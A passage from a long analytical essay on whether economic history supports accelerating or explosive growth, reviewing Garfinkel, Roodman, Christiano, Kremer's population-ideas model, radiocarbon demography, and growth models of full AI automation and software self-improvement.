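Garfinkel's 2020 post, *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, set off the most detailed debate on this question. He tested the claim in Kremer's 1993 paper that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the world economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century, and found very little support for it. Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to trace back to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Even if the figures are right, they show little acceleration. When Garfinkel fitted the hyperbolic equation to population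 up to 1700, the scale effect B was between about -0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes zero, the value for plain exponential growth.

So the statistical case for a positive B depends heavily on data from the last three centuries. Garfinkel thinks this is the wrong period for testing Kremer's theory, because every theory of the industrial revolution is consistent with growth rising then. Kremer's theory differs in predicting that growth was already rising beforehand.

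### The replies from Roodman and Christiano

Roodman objected that Garfinkel was mostly testing whether B equals 1, when the important question is whether it exceeds 0, since that is enough for growth to accelerate. Garfinkel's range excludes 1 but includes 0.3 and 0.5. Garfinkel accepted the criticism, but Roodman's own estimate for population (0.56, using data up to 2019) is also outside the range, just above it.

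Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed that the figures for the year 1 are too poor to show whether growth sped up during the farming era. He thought people should therefore move back towards whatever seemed most plausible before they saw those figures, which for him was gradual acceleration. A history with two jumps needs more parameters than a smooth curve, so any particular version of it starts out less likely. Gradual acceleration also resembles how technology usually improves, as people learn on the job, copy one another and make small changes to what they inherited. The idea that the two revolutions were sudden comes from the same kind of guesswork that Garfinkel rejects in the population figures.

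Christiano also tried a rougher test that compares long periods. If population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same rate would imply about 13,000-fold growth over the previous ten thousand years. That is much more than anyone believes, and the usual figures give about 42-fold. But he acknowledged that the test is fragile. If population only doubled between the years 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives 100-fold.

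The starting date matters even more. Few people farmed in 10,000 BCE, so a comparison that begins there mixes the effect of adopting farming with any later acceleration in growth among farmers. In the series Roodman uses, population doubled about every 990 years from 5000 BCE to the year 1, and about every 920 years from then to 1700. On those figures, population growth among farmers barely sped up.

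Garfinkel favours a break less because of world totals than because prominent economic historians, such as Joel Mokyr and Robert Allen, describe a change in how growth worked. In Allen's account, expanding trade raised English wages, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running. Growth in China between 200 and 1800, by contrast, came largely from new crops, reclaimed land and wider markets. Garfinkel lists seven such differences between pre-industrial and modern economies, including their sources of energy, financial institutions and use of organised research.

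Christiano answered that a longer list makes a jump less likely unless something caused all seven to change together, because independent changes would make the total rise gradually. Garfinkel replied that they did change within a few centuries of one another, whether or not anyone can explain why. He is right that one can observe a coincidence without explaining it, but then the list describes the break and adds little to the case for expecting one.

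### Counting people with radiocarbon dates

For the farming revolution, archaeologists have evidence of population growth that doesn't depend on the old world totals. Larger populations leave behind more charcoal, bones and other material that laboratories can date. Each radiocarbon measurement is uncertain, so researchers convert it into a probability distribution over calendar years. They add up the distributions for all the dates from a region and use the height of the resulting curve to represent relative population size. Older material is more likely to have decayed or washed away, so they scale up the earlier part of the curve. They then fit an exponential to the adjusted curve to get the growth rate.

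Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (2016), applied this method to 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the population there grew by 0.041% a year (±0.003 percentage points), a rate that doubles a population about every 1,700 years. To correct for lost material, their formula scales up dates from 13,000 years ago about 2.4 times as much as those from 6,000 years ago. Without this correction, the growth rate would be only modestly higher, at about 0.053% a year, or a doubling every 1,300 years.

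The people of Wyoming and Colorado were foragers throughout, while the Europeans in the study's comparison were farming or taking up farming, yet both groups' populations grew at the same rate within the margin of error. Bettinger's commentary, *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists* (2016), accepted the finding. If it holds generally, farming didn't speed up long-run population growth when it arrived, and the first of Hanson's two economic transitions needs another explanation.

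### How foragers could double in 1,700 years and in 200,000

A doubling time of 1,700 years is less than a hundredth of the roughly 200,000 years that the world totals imply for foragers. Growth at the faster rate, about 0.04% a year, can't have lasted very long. Zahid and colleagues calculate that if the population had grown at that rate until it reached a billion in 1800, there would have been only a handful of humans about 50,000 years ago.

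Newberry's picture of forager populations that repeatedly grew and collapsed could reconcile the figures. A population that doubles every 1,700 years doubles about 118 times in 200,000 years. To end up only twice as large as it began, it would also have to halve 117 times, or about once every 1,700 years.

The puzzle is bigger for foragers that anthropologists have studied directly. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, list growth rates from 0.26% a year among the Dobe !Kung of southern Africa to 2% among the Ache of Paraguay. Even at 1%, a hundred people would become billions in under 2,000 years. Gurven and Davison (2019), in *Periodic catastrophes over human evolutionary history are necessary to explain the forager population paradox*, argue that repeated disasters must have helped cancel such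 growth. Gurven told UC Santa Barbara's news service that the fastest-growing groups would need a catastrophe almost every couple of years to offset their growth, and others perhaps every fifty years. Several groups have had no huge catastrophe in the last century. Gurven and Davison's best explanation combines disasters with somewhat lower fertility and higher mortality than in the groups observed today.

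Tallavaara and Jørgensen put more weight on the limit that food supply sets on population. Foragers can't increase the food their land produces, so a growing group soon runs short. Tax records of the Sámi in northern Finland and Norway, who then lived mainly by hunting and gathering, show population growing by 1 to 3% a year in good periods and then crashing. War caused one of the crashes. Another, between 1645 and 1655, followed rapid population growth and complaints of hunger and scarce game.

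Radiocarbon dates are too imprecise to show short population cycles. When Tallavaara and Jørgensen simulated a population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years, and drew 5,000 artificial dates from it, the summed curve missed the cycles and followed only the average population, which depended on how much food the environment supplied. On this reading, the 0.04% growth rate in Wyoming and Colorado is the rate at which the population the environment could feed increased. It is not much evidence of how fast people multiplied when they had enough to eat.

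The limits on population were also unusual in this period. It began as the ice age was ending, when people were fairly new to the Americas, and the warmer climate that followed would have supported more of them. A doubling time of 1,700 years under those conditions is compatible with one of 200,000 years over the previous million years. But those conditions make the cause of the speed-up after 10,000 BCE less certain, since climate may have caused some of the growth that Hanson attributes to farming. Zahid and colleagues also suggest that the global climate, or something in human biology, regulated growth everywhere.

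Farmers, unlike foragers, can raise the limit on their own numbers by clearing land and breeding better crops. If Tallavaara and Jørgensen are right that forager populations couldn't keep growing unless nature became more productive, then having more foragers led to little or no extra food through better ideas. A single equation covering the last million years depends on that effect. This supports a real break at the start of farming, even if the break took thousands of years to show up in the totals.

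### Booms after farming, and some before it

Other regional studies find a boom after farming begins. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* checks radiocarbon dates against cemeteries, where a high share of young skeletons indicates a high birth rate. That share rose for about 720 years after the first farming, then stayed fairly level for nearly a thousand years. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models of radiocarbon dates* finds a considerable shift in the growth rate in Kyushu, in southern Japan, about a century after the earliest evidence of rice farming. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* uses 5,263 dates from the central Mediterranean and finds that activity rose from 8,100 years ago, peaked six centuries later, and then fell for about a thousand years.

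These booms don't necessarily contradict Zahid and colleagues, who measured growth over thousands of years and expected farming to cause shorter surges. Cemeteries can also show only that women had more children, not how many more people died, and the growth rate is the small difference between births and deaths. Using the death rates of modern foragers, Zahid and colleagues calculate that 4.11 births per woman give growth of 0.04% a year. Raising the number of births to 4.15 doubles the growth rate.

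In eastern North America, population growth came before farming. The population nearly doubled about 6,900 years ago and kept growing rapidly until 5,200 years ago, according to an analysis of more than 3,500 dates described in Archaeology's *Study Suggests Population Growth Spurred Plant Domestication* (2016). People there domesticated plants only around 5,000 years ago, so farming can't have caused that growth, though crowding may have led people to farm.

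All of this depends on the number of dates being a fair measure of the number of people. *Subsistence and population development from the Middle Neolithic B*, a study of southern Scandinavia, acknowledges the criticism that population changes are hard to distinguish from statistical noise in such curves. The number of dates also depends on what archaeologists choose to date. *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* uses a global database in which southern Asia has many dates from 8,000 to 4,000 years ago and none before or after, probably because researchers were interested in that period. Christiano worries that people who switch from foraging to farming also change what they build, burn and throw away, so the amount of datable material per person may change just when the method requires it to stay constant.

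Roodman nevertheless called the radiocarbon research his favourite part of Garfinkel's work, because it suggests that farming brought distinct accelerations in separate regions. Christiano was less impressed, noting that each region's curve bends at a different date and for a different supposed reason. He said that a smoothly accelerating model generates random histories that look much the same. Garfinkel himself thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data were nearly useless for choosing between the two accounts.

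### When English growth began

The industrial revolution has better records, and the longest are from England. Wages alone are a poor guide to productivity there, because plague kept changing the number of workers. After the Black Death of 1348, the survivors had more land each and earned more, without necessarily farming better. In *When Did Growth Begin?* (2025), Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson estimate how strongly population affected wages, to separate this effect from changes in productivity. They find no productivity growth between 1250 and 1600. Productivity then grew by about 2% a decade until 1800, and by about 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860.

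This looks like a break around 1600, two centuries before steam power mattered much. It weakens the case for continuous acceleration somewhat less than it seems to, because slow earlier growth could be hidden in the data. DeLong guessed that technical progress before 1500 was 5% a century. At that rate, productivity would have risen by less than a fifth between 1250 and 1600, which would be hard to distinguish from zero in wage records disrupted by plague. The change after 1600 is harder to reconcile with continuous acceleration, since 2% a decade is about 22% a century, more than four times DeLong's rate.

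The size of the second acceleration is less certain. In a 2021 draft, the same economists put productivity growth at 4% a decade before 1810 and 18% afterwards. When they revised the paper, they kept the starting date of 1600, but their estimate of the later acceleration became much smaller.

Estimates of growth in total British output have also been revised down. In 1962, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that output grew by about 3% a year between 1801 and 1831. Nicholas Crafts cut this to about 2% in 1985, partly because the older figures gave too much weight to cotton and other industries that grew exceptionally fast. In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, the economic historian Anton Howes pointed out that the size of an industry limits how much an invention in it can affect total output. Even an astonishing improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have raised total output,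 because nearly everyone farmed. A sudden change in technology can therefore produce a gradual change in national output, so the slower growth in the revised figures doesn't show that technology improved gradually.

Garfinkel's best argument for a break is that the Industrial Revolution began in Britain. China had about thirty times as many people and was similarly advanced, yet historians usually credit it with negligible technical progress in the same period. If a large population generates ideas, we would expect the revolution to have begun in China. Modern differences in growth between countries also seem too big for scale to explain. South Korea's economy grew perhaps ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history.

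Christiano thought that Europe was already unusually advanced by 1700 and had grown quickly for centuries, which made its later growth less mysterious. Another participant disputed this, noting that northern Europe in the year 1000 was a backwater with a lot of catching up to do, and that Chinese military technology was not far behind in the 1600s. Roodman answered that economists count institutions as part of technology, and that a larger population divided into more societies tries out more institutions. That could explain why some society would find a better arrangement, but not why a country with so few of the world's people found it first, except by luck.

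### A local jump in a smooth world total

Industry spread slowly between countries, which could hide an abrupt local jump in the world total. Christiano himself thought this the likeliest way for breaks to occur, with a small group outgrowing everyone else until it makes up a large part of the world. Suppose that all regions grow by 0.1% a year until one of them, with 1% of world output, suddenly starts growing by 2%. If the others never change, the world total behaves as follows:

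| Years after the jump | Region's share of world output | World growth per year | World doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.12% | 580 |
| 100 | 6% | 0.22% | 315 |
| 200 | 31% | 0.69% | 100 |
| 300 | 75% | 1.5% | 45 |

The region's growth rate changes only once, in a single year, but the world's doubling time shortens for three centuries. If other countries copy the leader one after another, world growth speeds up sooner, but still gradually. Someone who had only the last column might well fit a hyperbola to it. A sudden break in British growth followed by slow imitation could therefore also produce the smooth acceleration after 1500 that Christiano regards as strong evidence for his side.

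Garfinkel adds that a one-off event helped growth after 1500. Potatoes and maize arrived from the Americas and probably raised population across the Old World. He concedes that their arrival could also be seen as a result of progress in ships and navigation, which would make it part of the trend.

AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) plots the doubling time of world output against its level, both on logarithmic scales, and finds that the industrial revolution falls almost perfectly on trend. The world totals therefore fit easily with one long acceleration, though AI Impacts calls this analysis "very crude" and takes no considered view on the question.

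### Was the output of 1820 a surprise?

For a sharper test, Roodman fitted his model only to data from 10,000 BCE to 1700, then calculated how surprising the actual output of 1820 would have been. The p-value was about 0.1, meaning that if the model were true, a result at least this extreme would occur about one time in ten.

On its own, this is weak evidence for a break, since researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they reject a model. It is also weak support for the model, because the data before 1700 are few and rough, so a forecast based on them has to allow for a wide range of outcomes.

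Roodman repeated the exercise for other dates, each time fitting the model only to earlier data. Output was high relative to the forecasts throughout the first century of the industrial revolution, and it has been low since 1960. Long runs like these also made his preferred fit to the full data fail one of its checks. Roodman concluded that he couldn't treat the revolutions as mere noise around a steady trend, and that growth may speed up in episodes. He also thought it quite possible that all the episodes are over.

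However, he knew of no simple equation that produces episodes. Garfinkel pointed to several formal models with a break in them, including some in which industry overtakes farming once technology is good enough. But these describe one transition that their designers already knew about. Until someone has a model that predicts how often breaks come and how large they are, researchers can't put the break account through the test that Roodman set for his own.

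Garfinkel's best guess is less tidy than either model. He suspects that growth in each era before industry was irregular beneath a rough upper limit, and that the limit later rose. The evidence on foragers fits this well. So do the European booms that ended in long plateaus, although the dates are too coarse to rule out slow underlying growth.

### New causes or only scale

If growth sped up in separate breaks, each break needed a new cause. People had to start producing food instead of finding it, and later had to replace muscle with coal and chance discoveries with organised research. A larger economy doesn't guarantee another such change, so anyone who forecasts a third break has to identify its cause and show that it would remove a limit as important as the ones removed before. History offers some encouragement for such a forecast. AI Impacts notes that a revolution that departed from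 the trend would suggest that particular technologies can sometimes change global growth.

In the continuous account, growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger because more people and more output produce more ideas, so no special invention is needed. The slowdown since the 1960s is therefore harder to reconcile with this account than with the break account, in which long periods of steady or slowing growth between revolutions are normal.

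Neither account makes another acceleration very unlikely. Christiano treats each doubling of output as a fresh chance for growth to speed up, and his forecast from history alone is "maybe, maybe not". Garfinkel thinks that someone who knew only that growth had jumped twice should give better than even odds to at least one more jump, though he doesn't say when. According to Cold Takes, evidence that the past contained little continuous acceleration would somewhat weaken the case for explosive growth but not defeat it, because the case relies mainly on economic models of what happens when machines can do research and produce goods without people.

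## The feedback between people and ideas, and whether AI could restore it

The usual explanation for growth that speeds up as the economy gets bigger is a loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. If falling birth rates broke this loop, AI might restore it, because output could buy machines that do people's work.

### Kremer's theory

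Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. Every farmer can copy the design of a plough, for example, even though only one can use a given plough at a time. Designing it takes the same effort whether a thousand people will use it or a million. So if everyone has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast.

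The rest of the model is Malthusian. Output is A × P^(1−ρ), where A is the level of technology, P is the population and ρ is land's share of output. Income per person is therefore A / P^ρ. Since it always returns to subsistence, P^ρ has to rise in proportion to A. If ρ is one-third, technology that is 1% better ends up supporting about 3% more people. Together, the two assumptions give:

growth rate of technology = g × P

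growth rate of population = (g / ρ) × P

Here g is each person's inventiveness. The population equation is hyperbolic, with a scale effect of 1. Von Foerster and his colleagues had fitted the same equation in 1960 without any economic theory.

The scale effect is exactly 1 because Kremer assumes that an invention raises output by the same percentage however advanced technology already is. He also considers inventions that each add a fixed amount, so each is a smaller percentage gain than the last. In that case, with a land share of one-third, population growth is proportional to P^(2/3), so it still accelerates, but more slowly.

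Kremer's theory doesn't imply that populous countries grow faster than small ones, because countries can use each other's inventions. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire, but it could use inventions from all over the world. This partly answers Garfinkel's question about why the industrial revolution began in Britain rather than in the far more populous China. Kremer also allows inventiveness to vary with income and institutions, which could explain why China invented less per person. With those additions, however, the theory no longer predicts which country will industrialise first, so the fact that Britain did is not evidence for it and is at most weak evidence against it. A fair test needs populations that couldn't learn from one another.

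### Regions cut off by rising seas

Such populations formed at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE, when melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Kremer assumed that all four regions started with similar technology and the same population density, so the larger ones had more people. His theory then predicts that the larger regions advanced faster until European voyages reconnected all four.

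| Region | Land (million km²) | Population around 1500 (millions) | People per km² | People per km² in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

By 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by size. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, with their cities, farms and calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even some Australian tools, such as boomerangs and spear-throwers. If size made no difference, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24. Kremer adds Flinders Island, near Tasmania, where the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. This lowers the chance to 1 in 120.

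The model's numerical predictions are less accurate. It predicts about 2 million people in the Americas, while Kremer's figure is 14 million, which is at the low end of published estimates. Matching the Old World's population also requires a g/ρ about three to six times the value Kremer got from world totals. He suggests several reasons, including errors in the starting population and differences in land quality.

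Other advantages could have produced the same order. Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that Eurasia seems to have had more plants and animals suitable for domestication than Australia. Larger landmasses tend to have more such species, so land area could matter even if population had no effect on ideas.

Tasmania is harder to explain that way, because its people lost technology they once had, such as bone tools. According to Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, theirs was the longest isolation known in human history. Discover's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* describes a mathematical model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in which Tasmania's population fell below the number needed to pass complex skills from one generation to the next. In Kremer's model, a small population instead has few new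 ideas. Population size matters in both models, but a minimum number of people for preserving skills doesn't imply that a billion people will invent twice as fast as half a billion.

### How the loop broke

Kremer's theory predicts that the loop will eventually break. The simple version assumes that population adjusts instantly to better technology, but people can multiply only so fast. As technological progress speeds up, population falls further behind, and incomes rise. Kremer then adds the demographic transition, so that once incomes pass a certain level, further progress leads to smaller families.

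Davidson dates this change to about 1880 in developed countries. The loop had required both labour and technology to grow in response to output, but labour no longer did. Higher output could still lead to more machines, but without more workers to use them, each extra machine added less to output than the one before.

This explains why growth in the leading economies stopped speeding up, but not why output per person then grew at a fairly steady 2% a year. The best-known explanation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who changed the equation for ideas:

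growth rate of technology = δ × A^(−β) × R^λ

R is the amount of research, and δ is a constant. If the exponent λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their progress, because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances.

Growth in this equation is steady when research increases just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. This gives:

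steady growth of technology = (λ / β) × growth of research

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that λ/β is about 0.32 for the United States economy, so β is about 3.1 if λ is 1. With these values, once technology has doubled, improving it by another 1% takes 8.6 times as much research. If research grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 1.3%. If research stops growing, the growth rate of technology falls by almost 90% by the time technology has doubled.

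In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad compares this to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish to catch are soon gone. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but doing so took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

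Estimates of λ/β depend on how one measures research. Kremer made an early estimate of 2 by assuming that technology grew by 2% a year and population by 1%. But the share of people doing research has risen, so population growth understates the growth of research and makes ideas look easier to find than they are. This is a good reason to prefer Bloom's estimate.

Jones's theory also implies that the steady growth of the last century was temporary. It depended on the number of researchers growing exponentially, which can't continue for long once population stops growing. Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that population growth ultimately explains the steady growth. He is therefore inclined to expect growth to slow this century if advanced AI isn't developed, and he considers stagnation highly plausible in that case.

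### What happens if machines can do all the work

If AI systems and robots could do every job, including research, a society could increase its workforce by building more of them, just as farming societies once did by feeding more children. Davidson argues that this would restore the old feedback loop, with AI systems in place of people. Growth sped up when more output last led to more labour, so he thinks we should expect by default that it would speed up again.

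The result also depends on how hard ideas are to find and how much production depends on fixed resources such as land. Let K be the stock of machines, including those that do the work of people, and let ρ now be the share of output due to fixed resources. Output is then A × K^(1−ρ). A constant fraction of output goes into building new machines, and a constant fraction of the machines do research.

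Suppose that the stock of machines grows at a steady rate k. Research then also grows at k, so by Jones's equation, technology approaches a growth rate of (λ/β) × k. The growth rate of output is the sum of the contributions from technology and machines:

growth of output = (λ/β + 1 − ρ) × k

If this is greater than k, output grows faster than the stock of machines. Each year's investment is then larger relative to the existing stock, so the stock grows faster too, and growth accelerates. The condition for acceleration is:

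λ/β > ρ

With Bloom's estimate of 0.32 and a resource share of 0.1, the condition holds easily. When the stock of machines grows by 1%, output grows by about 1.22%, since machines contribute 0.9% directly and technology adds 0.32%. The condition would fail only if fixed resources accounted for more than about a third of output. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reach the same condition in *Explosive growth from AI automation*.

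Today's economy is different because people still do most of the work. If machines contribute 30% of output, labour 60% and land 10%, then 1% more machines directly adds only 0.3% to output. Even if research could grow in step with machines, the total gain would be 0.62%, so growth wouldn't accelerate. Full automation would change this, even with ideas as hard to find as before, because output could then buy more labour.

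The same condition applies to Kremer's farming economy. Combining Jones's equation with Malthusian population growth gives a scale effect of λ − βρ, which is positive when λ/β is greater than ρ. With a land share of 0.1 and the modern estimates, the scale effect is 0.69, not far from Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for world output. But Kremer considered one-third a generous estimate of land's share in poor economies, and at that level the scale effect is slightly below zero. If land mattered that much, the loop could have sped up growth only if ideas were easier to find in the past than they are now. The AI argument doesn't depend on resolving this, because it relies on modern values of β and ρ, but the uncertainty weakens the claim that the mechanism has already operated in the past.

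### Acceleration without a speed

The condition λ/β > ρ shows whether growth speeds up, but not how quickly. With the numbers above, the acceleration is surprisingly gentle. Ignoring wear and tear on machines, the model settles on a hyperbolic path with a scale effect of:

B = (λ − βρ) / (1 + β + λ − βρ)

This is about 0.14, a quarter of Roodman's historical estimate, because machines and technology both take time to build up. Each doubling of output takes about 90% as long as the previous one. If growth followed this path from a starting rate of 3% a year, it would take about 210 years to reach 30%.

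Growth could jump when machines first become able to replace workers. But even if it jumped straight to 30% a year, output would not double within a month until about 26 years later, when the economy would be more than 20 billion times as large. Something outside the model seems very likely to intervene first. A forecast of doublings in weeks therefore needs further assumptions about how cheaply and quickly people can build machines, or how much more productive the machines are than people.

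*Explosive growth from AI automation* gives three reasons why AI might drive explosive growth. The first is the returns condition. The second is that the number of AI workers could grow very fast even if technology did not improve. In this simpler model, growth exceeds 30% a year only if an AI worker costs no more than $150,000 times the savings rate raised to the power 10/7. At 2023 hardware prices, and assuming that AI software is as efficient as the brain, an AI worker would cost about $15,000, so saving a fifth of income would be enough.

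This is a much more direct argument for fast growth, but it depends on a very uncertain estimate of how much computation the brain does. A figure ten times higher, which researchers also consider plausible, raises the cost to $150,000, and society would have to invest all its output to reach the same growth rate. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots. However, the price of computation was halving about every two and a half years, which could make AI workers much cheaper by the time anyone knows how to build them.

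Their third driver is a large one-off gain. Suppose AI makes 90% of tasks almost free, and everyone moves to the remaining 10%. Output rises a hundredfold if the ease of substituting one task for another is near the low end of its plausible range. If this took ten years, growth would average 58% a year, but over forty years it would average only 12%, which isn't explosive. The hundredfold rise also depends on AI supplying practically unlimited work on the automated tasks.

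These arguments led to different probabilities. In 2021, Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. He estimated a chance of more than 30% that people would develop sufficiently advanced AI in time, and a chance of more than one in three that it would then cause explosive growth. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of their paper, puts the odds at "perhaps slightly better than even".

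Growth economists have given much lower forecasts. In the survey that Davidson considered the most comprehensive, experts expected output per person to grow by about 2.1% a year to 2100, and all of them thought it at least 90% likely that growth would average less than 5%. But the survey gave them growth rates only for the twentieth century and didn't mention advanced AI, so their answers are good evidence of what economists expected by default, but not of what they would expect if machines could replace workers.

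### AI that improves only its own software

More recent models describe a narrower loop, in which AI systems improve their own software on a fixed amount of hardware. This could start well before machines can do every job, and without new chip factories. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains how these models work and questions some of their conclusions.

In the standard version, A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it does with a given amount of computing. If the hardware is fixed, the amount of AI research is proportional to A, so Jones's equation becomes:

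growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Growth now accelerates only if λ/β is above 1, compared with 0.1 in the full-automation example. The condition is stricter because better software is the only source of extra research. In the full-automation model, a society can also spend its growing output on more machines, which makes up for most of the increase in difficulty.

Bloom's estimate of 0.32 fails this test by a wide margin. Each doubling of efficiency would take more than four times as long as the one before, so the loop would soon fade. The same numbers therefore imply accelerating growth if the whole economy is automated, but a slowdown if AI improves only its own software.

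But an estimate for the whole American economy may not apply to software. Research on chips suggests a very different value. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, which is about three-million-fold growth. If this took eighteen times as much research by the end, β is only about 0.2, and λ/β is about 5. This loop depends on β for AI software, which neither estimate measures.

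Researchers have adapted this model in several ways. In 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden modelled a mixture of human and AI researchers, with the AI share growing as software improves. Daniel Eth and Davidson looked at AI systems that shorten the time needed to train their successors. In 2026, Davidson, Houlden, Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek modelled the feedback from AI systems that match people at research and development. Ord points out that models of efficiency describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence. He suggests treating them as a lower limit, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

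Ord's main criticism is that these models treat feedback as continuous. In practice, researchers have to finish an improvement before the improved system can help with the next one. He calls the time this loop takes the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of improvements fit into any finite period, and a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity. The economy in Roodman's example, which grows from 1 to 4, 36 and 1,764, stays finite for the same reason.

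Capability can become infinite at a finite date only if generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Ord gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, since training a new model or developing a new way of making chips takes some minimum amount of time.

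He sketches a more plausible sequence in which AI first shortens the generation time, and progress speeds up. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, progress continues at a fast but steady exponential rate, then levels off as improvements run out. For example, if every generation doubled efficiency and took at least three months, the doubling time would stop falling at three months.

Ord's distinction also affects how to interpret falling doubling times. If each generation brings a bigger proportional improvement than the last, the doubling time can keep shrinking towards zero even though the generation time never changes. So ever shorter doublings don't show that growth will become infinite at a particular date. Growth could still be dangerously fast, though. Ord notes that a tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would fit a decade of AI progress into each year.

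Even a very successful software loop doesn't make the world economy double as fast as software efficiency does. In a model with fixed hardware, A measures how efficiently AI uses computers. World output also requires factories, energy and materials, which the model leaves out.

### Can AI outrun the rising difficulty of research?

Thorstad argues that research would get harder for AI, as it has for people. One reason it has become harder for people is that they must keep track of a large body of knowledge, which AI systems may do better. But he thinks the underlying difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so once the easy discoveries have been made, AI would also be left with the harder ones. Even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

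The first part of this argument is right, but it doesn't show that growth must slow down, because the amount of research also compounds. In the full-automation example above, each 1% improvement in technology means that 3.1% more research is needed to keep technology improving at the same rate. The economy can supply that research because machines multiply faster than that. Davidson had already replied to the general objection in 2021 by pointing out that his models include diminishing returns, and Thorstad acknowledges that both Davidson and Roodman build declining research productivity into their models.

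Thorstad is also arguing against the claim that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which is different from their claim. He says that weaker claims about economic growth deserve serious consideration. His objection is strongest against AI that improves only its own software, where the loop does fade if β is as high as 3.1. His example of chips supports it less well, because an eighteen-fold rise in research, though expensive, is small next to a three-million-fold improvement in the product.

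Epoch AI considers it very unlikely that diminishing returns alone will block explosive growth. It admits there is little evidence on how steep they are, but the best estimates suggest they are not nearly steep enough to do so. It adds that the number of AI workers could still grow quickly even if research stalled.

Thorstad's better argument is that a high return to research at one point in history can't show that returns will stay high through many rounds of improvement. The same objection applies to β. The models assume that each doubling of technology makes further progress harder by the same factor, so ideas never run out altogether. Ord agrees that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, though he counts them as some evidence. Bloom's estimate describes research by people at roughly today's level of technology. Using it for the first few doublings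 after full automation is reasonable, but the forecast of an economy billions of times larger requires it to hold for more than thirty.

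## How fast output could double

If full automation made growth accelerate, output might double in years, months or weeks. The speed would depend mainly on how long the stock of machines takes to produce a copy of itself, including the factories, mines and power stations it depends on. Low saving, regulation and tasks that machines can't do may slow the process, and physical resources limit how long it can last.

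### How long factories take to copy themselves

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, start from how long factories take to build today. A power plant or high-tech factory takes about one to three years, ignoring permits. They suppose that automated factories can build an equal number of new ones in two years, and that three-quarters of them are doing so at any time while the rest make other goods. The number of factories then grows by 75% every two years, doubling about every two and a half years. That is growth of 32% a year, just above the threshold for explosive growth, though the whole economy would grow that fast only once automated factories made up most of it.

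By one estimate, a robot could pay for itself in under six months. A robot that works nearly around the clock puts in about five times the hours of a full-time employee, so if it replaced a job that pays $50,000 a year, it would earn about $250,000 a year. The estimate assumes that the robot costs $100,000, plus $25,000 a year for power and upkeep. If its owner spent all the earnings on more robots, their number would double about every six months.

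That figure is a poor guide to the whole economy because it values the robot's work at today's wages, which would fall as robots multiplied. Robots also need workplaces and materials. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) includes the rest of the supply chain. Binder works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and uses AGI to mean AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.

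Binder starts from the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which list what each of 402 industries buys from every other. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds. Steelmaking, for example, needs ore, coal and electricity, and a new steelworks needs machinery, which is itself made with steel. Binder looks for the mix of industries in which the output of every good can grow at the same percentage rate, with nothing going to consumption. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate this rate, which is the fastest an economy can sustain with a given set of production methods.

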